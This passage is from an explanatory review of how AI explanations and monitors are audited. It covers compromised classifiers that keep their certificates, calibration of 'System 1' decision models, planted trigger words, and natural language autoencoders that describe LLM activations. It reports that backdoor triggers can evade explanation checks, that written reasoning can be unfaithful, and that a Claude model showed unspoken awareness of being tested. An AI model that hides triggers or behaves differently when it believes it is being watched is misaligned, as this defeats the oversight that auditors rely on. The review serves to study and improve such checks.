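| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0.177 | 88% |

Accuracy rose as the attacker took control, and coverage stayed the same. Only explanation drift worsened, but it never reached the paper's limit, so even the most heavily compromised classifier would have kept its certificate. A clean classifier trained on 1,200 messages would have lost its certificate because its drift was 0.238.

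In a similar attack on a language model, the explanation check missed the trigger because the researchers had computed the explanations on clean text, which did not contain it.

Their tests of gradual change are closer to the hospital's problem. Over five months, the accuracy of a Telegram classifier trained on 2,400 messages fell from 84% to 65%. Its explanation drift stayed at 0.18 because the measure depends on the trained weights, not the new messages. Shakhovska and colleagues also describe a monitor that combines input drift, explanation stability and predictive uncertainty, and tracks rising error without labels. But the supplementary table for this monitor lists only one signal, a confidence measure equal to 1 minus the model's top probability.

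Across test conditions, the prediction signals alone explained 75% of the variation in error on Telegram, the explanation signals alone explained 14%, and the two together explained 76%. On posts from Reddit, the figures were 57%, 25% and 67%, so adding the explanation signals gained 10 percentage points there, compared with 1 on Telegram.

### Whether the two results conflict

The chest X-ray study and the theorem concern different failures. Chapagai and colleagues tried to identify individual wrong readings after an ordinary change of hospital. The theorem is about a dependence that certification data never activate, and its check is applied to the whole model before deployment. The theorem can hold even if heatmaps are useless for finding ordinary errors, and the X-ray results don't show that the model's confidence would expose a backdoor.

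The recommendations conflict only if a hospital treats one check as enough for both purposes. Suppose a model has learned to report pneumonia whenever a certain tag appears at the edge of an X-ray, but no test image has the tag. Neither the model's accuracy nor its heatmaps on the test images would reveal the problem. On tagged X-rays, the model would probably report pneumonia with high confidence, so a monitor based on the margin would rate these errors among the safest readings. A heatmap that highlighted the tag would have low chest concentration, which might give a better warning.

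The X-ray study didn't plant such a tag, so it doesn't rule this out. Heatmaps would help less if the shortcut were a chest drain, because a drain lies inside the chest. The earlier experiments with planted tags also found that heatmaps highlight even tags the model does not use. Before deployment, an auditor could paste tags, drains and other likely artefacts onto ordinary X-rays and record whether the model's answers change.

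## Auditing explanations of language models

A deletion test on a language model removes words instead of pixels. This is awkward with a chatbot, because every altered input produces a new written answer that someone has to compare with the old one. SHAP needs hundreds of altered inputs. *Decision models*, a recent kind of language model, avoid this problem because they don't write text. Delaunay (2026) audited seven of them in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*

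A decision model receives a text and one or more questions, each with a fixed list of answers, such as "immediate", "urgent" and "non-urgent" for an emergency patient. It returns a probability for each answer after a single run through the network. These models are nicknamed "System 1" after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. They suit small decisions inside larger programs, such as where to send a request or whether a case needs a human. The company TypeSafe AI introduced the format with its model Jev, and other companies have since published models that anyone can download. The seven models in the audit have between 0.4 and 27 billion parameters, or learned numbers.

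These models returned identical outputs for identical requests, and the faster ones produced a SHAP explanation from 512 altered inputs in under a minute. But a decision model does not output reasons, so its users can rely only on the numbers.

### Confidence and accuracy

Delaunay ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Besides the probabilities, Ollama returns a number called "confidence". Its documentation describes the number only loosely, so Delaunay worked out the formula from the outputs:

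confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p is the highest probability and K is the number of possible answers. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the confidence is 0.844. An earlier release of Ollama used a formula based on entropy, which gives 0.632 for the same case. A developer who sent every case below 0.7 to a human would have stopped sending this one after the update, although the model had not changed.

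When the number of answers is fixed, this confidence ranks cases in the same order as the highest probability, so it is no better as a baseline for finding errors. It can also mislead if a developer merges answers after calculating it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "yes", 0.30 for "no" and 0.30 for "unclear", and the developer combines the last two into "not yes". The merged answer has a probability of 0.60, but the reported confidence is still 0.10.

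To compare probabilities with accuracy, Delaunay grouped the predictions by their highest probability and measured the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each group. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If 200 predictions have an average probability of 95% and 90% are correct, and another 100 have an average probability of 70% and 70% are correct, the error is ⅔ × 0.05, or about 0.033.

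The table gives accuracy, with calibration error in brackets, on 300 cases per task. The first task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. The second is the same, but with pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. For example, "If the nurse called, the doctor left" contains "the nurse called" but doesn't imply it. The third is triage, or sorting emergency patients by urgency.

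| Model | Sentence pairs | Shared-word traps | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 96% (0.052) | 74% (0.178) | 49% (0.150) |
| Tev1-0.8B | 87% (0.037) | 68% (0.189) | 62% (0.166) |
| d1-3B | 92% (0.071) | 94% (0.064) | 90% (0.134) |
| Tev1-4B | 93% (0.029) | 93% (0.030) | 98% (0.108) |
| Nimble-9B | 94% (0.024) | 89% (0.087) | 99.7% (0.090) |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 88% (0.069) | 92% (0.075) | 97% (0.098) |
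| Clef-27B | 92% (0.049) | 92% (0.025) | 100% (0.073) |

Laya was the most accurate model on ordinary sentence pairs, but it got only 16% of traps like the nurse example right. Its good calibration on the first task did not predict this failure. The larger models' calibration errors on triage come mostly from too little confidence. Clef-27B got every case right, so its calibration error of 0.073 means that it gave its answers an average probability of about 93%.

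A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. When the question was "Does the patient require immediate care?", Laya had the lowest error of any model, 0.025, but missed two thirds of the life-threatening emergencies. Most larger models erred the other way and also answered yes for nearly all urgent patients, although the answer key counted only those who needed resuscitation. Stating this criterion in the question raised the accuracy of the five larger models that Delaunay retested by 15 to 25 percentage points, so much of the apparent failure came from the original wording.

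### Option order and bundled questions

A decision model can answer several questions in one request, and Jev's documentation encourages this to save compute. Delaunay sent 900 inputs with a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question, first in separate requests and then in one. Combining the questions changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers. Four of the seven models gave nearly the same answers either way. Laya was one of them, because Ollama passes it each question separately even when they arrive in one request.

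No question order kept answers stable for every model. Clef-Flash-9B changed 13.1% of its yes-or-no answers when the yes-or-no question came second and 0.9% when it came first. Nimble-9B's answers changed more on whichever question came first. Adding an irrelevant question about whether the text was in English changed almost nothing, so the effect seems to depend more on the questions having related content than on the length of the request.

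Shuffling the possible answers changed 9.8% of Tev1-0.8B's choices and 2.9% of Tev1-4B's, compared with at most 1.3% for the other four models in that test.

These results limit which deployments an explanation covers. Delaunay computed all attributions on single-question requests. If a developer deploys Nimble-9B with bundled questions, these attributions may explain answers that the deployed system does not give. The auditor should use the same request format as the deployed system, including the order of the questions and options.

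### Do attributions find the clinical evidence?

Software assembled the synthetic triage notes from neutral filler and clinical signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, and added an alarming but irrelevant detail to a third of them. Delaunay therefore knew which words ought to matter. For each note, he took as many top-ranked words as there were words of clinical evidence, and counted how many of them were part of that evidence. The audit covered 40 notes and included only correct predictions.

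For Tev1-0.8B, the share was 48% to 56%, depending on the explainer and question type, compared with about 33% for random rankings. The irrelevant details made up 12% to 19% of the top-ranked words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Across the six models that Delaunay explained, the share ranged from 40% for Laya to 58% for Nimble-9B. A perfect score would be suspicious, because the clinical sentences also contain words such as "there" and "is", which a good model may ignore.

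The simplest explainer, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls. It agreed best with the clinical evidence but did worse than SHAP on the deletion test, so the most plausible explanations were again not the most faithful. For Tev1-0.8B's triage choices, leave-one-out had a deletion area of 0.197, compared with 0.122 for SHAP (lower is better).

One note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech who had come by ambulance "at a relative's insistence". Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to keep the probability high, so leave-one-out put "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" in its top five. SHAP ranked "slurred" first but "ambulance" second, ahead of "sudden" and "droop". The clinical labels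 can't be used to determine whether the model responds to "ambulance", but if it does, SHAP has correctly exposed reliance on weak evidence.

Probabilities near 1 hide how much each word contributes. If removing a word lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay therefore also ran SHAP on the log-odds, an option in the standard software. This ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first for the stroke note but brought no consistent improvement on ordinary text.

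### Planted rules and pairs of words

Delaunay planted rules in the questions to test explanations against a known answer, much as earlier researchers planted shortcuts in image models. One routine note about sunburn contained the out-of-place word "saffron", and the question told the model to classify any note with that word as immediate. Without the rule, the models gave such notes less than a 2% chance of being immediate, so if a model follows the rule, the correct explanation is "saffron".

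The benchmark has 300 cases, 50 for each of six variants. Some rules apply if the note contains either of two code words, and others only if it contains both. The correct explanation is known only when the model follows the rule, so Delaunay first checked whether each model did. The five models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85% to 96% of cases, while Laya almost never did. Delaunay then explained only the cases in which the model had followed the rule.

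A rule with two code words shows what attributions to single words leave out. Let f be 1 if the model answers "immediate" and 0 otherwise:

| | Either word suffices | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| f(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| f(first) | 1 | 0 |
| f(second) | 1 | 0 |
| f(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

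If either word is enough, the word that SHAP reveals first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each word's Shapley value is 0.5 under both rules. The values correctly identify the words that matter but not the rule that combines them. Leave-one-out does distinguish the rules, but it gives both words zero when either is enough, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

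The last row measures how far the effect of the pair differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

For "either", this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the words are redundant. For "both", it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so they have an effect only together.

The benchmark results fit this arithmetic. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, pooled over six models:

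| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP | SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

To recover the rule as well, Delaunay computed interactions among the five top-ranked words, which takes 32 runs of the model. On the probability scale, this recovered the two-word "either" rule in 88% of evaluations and the "both" rule in 100%. On the log-odds scale, it recovered them in 98% and 91%. Log-odds reveal the effects of redundant words that are hard to see when probabilities are near 1, but they also magnify trivial differences near zero, which makes the "both" rule harder to recover. For example, a change from 0.0001 to 0.001 is negligible as a probability but adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

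The auditor doesn't know in advance which scale will suit the rule. Delaunay gets around this by deleting the rest of the note and running the model on both words, each word alone, and neither. The sign of the interaction was right in 98% to 100% of these tests. However, he ran them on the true code words, which an auditor would first have to find.

Outside a planted benchmark, the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose the log-odds start at −2 and each of two words adds 4. The probabilities are then 0.12 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. The interaction is −0.64 on the probability scale, which suggests the words are redundant, but zero on the log-odds scale. An audit that reports an interaction should therefore state the scale.

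Interactions matter in ordinary text too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which a name appears in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting the name doesn't show that the model matched the two occurrences. In the decision-model audit, the sum of single-word effects also described the models poorly. On one sentence-pair task, it explained a median of 3% of the variation in probability across altered inputs and 33% of the variation in log-odds.

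### Predicting unseen decisions

If an explanation is informative, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Delaunay asked four other language models to predict Tev1-0.8B's answers to 55 planted-rule notes. They saw each note and a summary of the explanation but not the rule itself. The table shows how many of the 55 answers they predicted correctly:

| Predicting model | No explanation | SHAP on log-odds | SHAP and interaction signs |
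|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 44 | 44 | 54 |
| Nimble-9B | 41 | 44 | 53 |
| Gemma4-8B | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| Tev1-4B | 44 | 45 | 44 |

Attributions alone helped very little. Adding interaction signs greatly helped two models and made almost no difference to the others. Gemma4-31B's entire gain came from the ten notes that contained only one of the two required code words. Without the signs, it predicted all ten wrongly, apparently because it treated one code word as enough. With the signs, it predicted all ten correctly.

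This is good evidence that interactions contain information that single-word attributions lack, but it comes from one small model and artificial rules. It also shows that the reader must be able to use the information, and two of the four models tested as readers mostly could not.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

Explanations based on input words don't show what a model computes between its input and its answer. Chatbot developers often read the reasoning that a model writes before answering, but this text can be unfaithful. When researchers cut it short or inserted errors, the answer often stayed the same. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

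An alternative is to examine the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. Nobody can read these numbers directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to turn them into English. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study:

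- The **verbaliser** receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
- The **reconstructor** reads only that description and tries to recover the original activation.

Training rewards the pair for bringing the reconstruction ĥ close to the original activation h. The usual score is the share of variation explained:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

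where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, each on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

The two parts could score well by developing a private code instead of using readable English. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting from that style. The summaries described the text that came before each activation, as a stand-in for what the model might be computing. This training makes the descriptions fluent but may also bias them.

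### Why reconstruction is not an independent check

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pass the reconstruction test and still be false. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, a description with a false second part could score as well as one with a true second part. If the second part does affect the score, it is rewarded for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not it is true.

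The test also isn't independent, because training rewards the verbaliser for passing it. A high score shows that training met its objective. Šekrst and Geld hold that a check is independent only if the verbaliser's training had no chance to adapt to it and the check can prove the description wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most damage, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones. A false claim can therefore help reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of invented details stayed flat.

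The result for true claims shows that the score is somewhat related to accuracy. But the experiment tested only claims about the text, which a reader can check anyway. It didn't test claims about what the model is doing, so the score can't certify those, and how many of them are false is still unknown.

An independent check is to change the activation and observe the original model. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified Texas. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the analysis had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

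Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar check on a rhyming poem. A description of Claude's activation suggested that the model was planning to end a line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's original activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose automating this procedure for a sample of descriptions and labeling as a hypothesis every untested claim about what an activation does.

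Even this check may not confirm the whole description. The added difference carries information about mice, so the model might respond to it as it would to a prompt that mentioned mice. That would show that the activation can influence the ending, but not that it contained a plan. An auditor could test this by adding the difference from an edit that mentions "mouse" but no plan to rhyme. If that worked equally well, the original test would not support the word "planning".

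The problem is most serious for unspoken awareness of being tested, the behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. When the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic, this measure of awareness changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but that state might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

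Planted behaviour gives a clearer test, as it did for the decision models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave autoencoders to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and some found the cause without seeing the model's training data. This shows that the descriptions can guide an investigation towards the cause. In an ordinary model, however, there is no planted behaviour to check the result against.

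### How developers use these tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across the descriptions, treating those themes as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026 that it was focusing more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, often to find out what led a model to act as it did.

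A monitor needs a different test from a single description, because its value depends on how many problems it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations involves serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would then be real. The alarms could still be used to select conversations for closer review, but they would be a poor basis for shutting a system down automatically. A reconstruction score doesn't measure either error rate, so a developer would have to measure them using conversations with known misconduct and ordinary ones.
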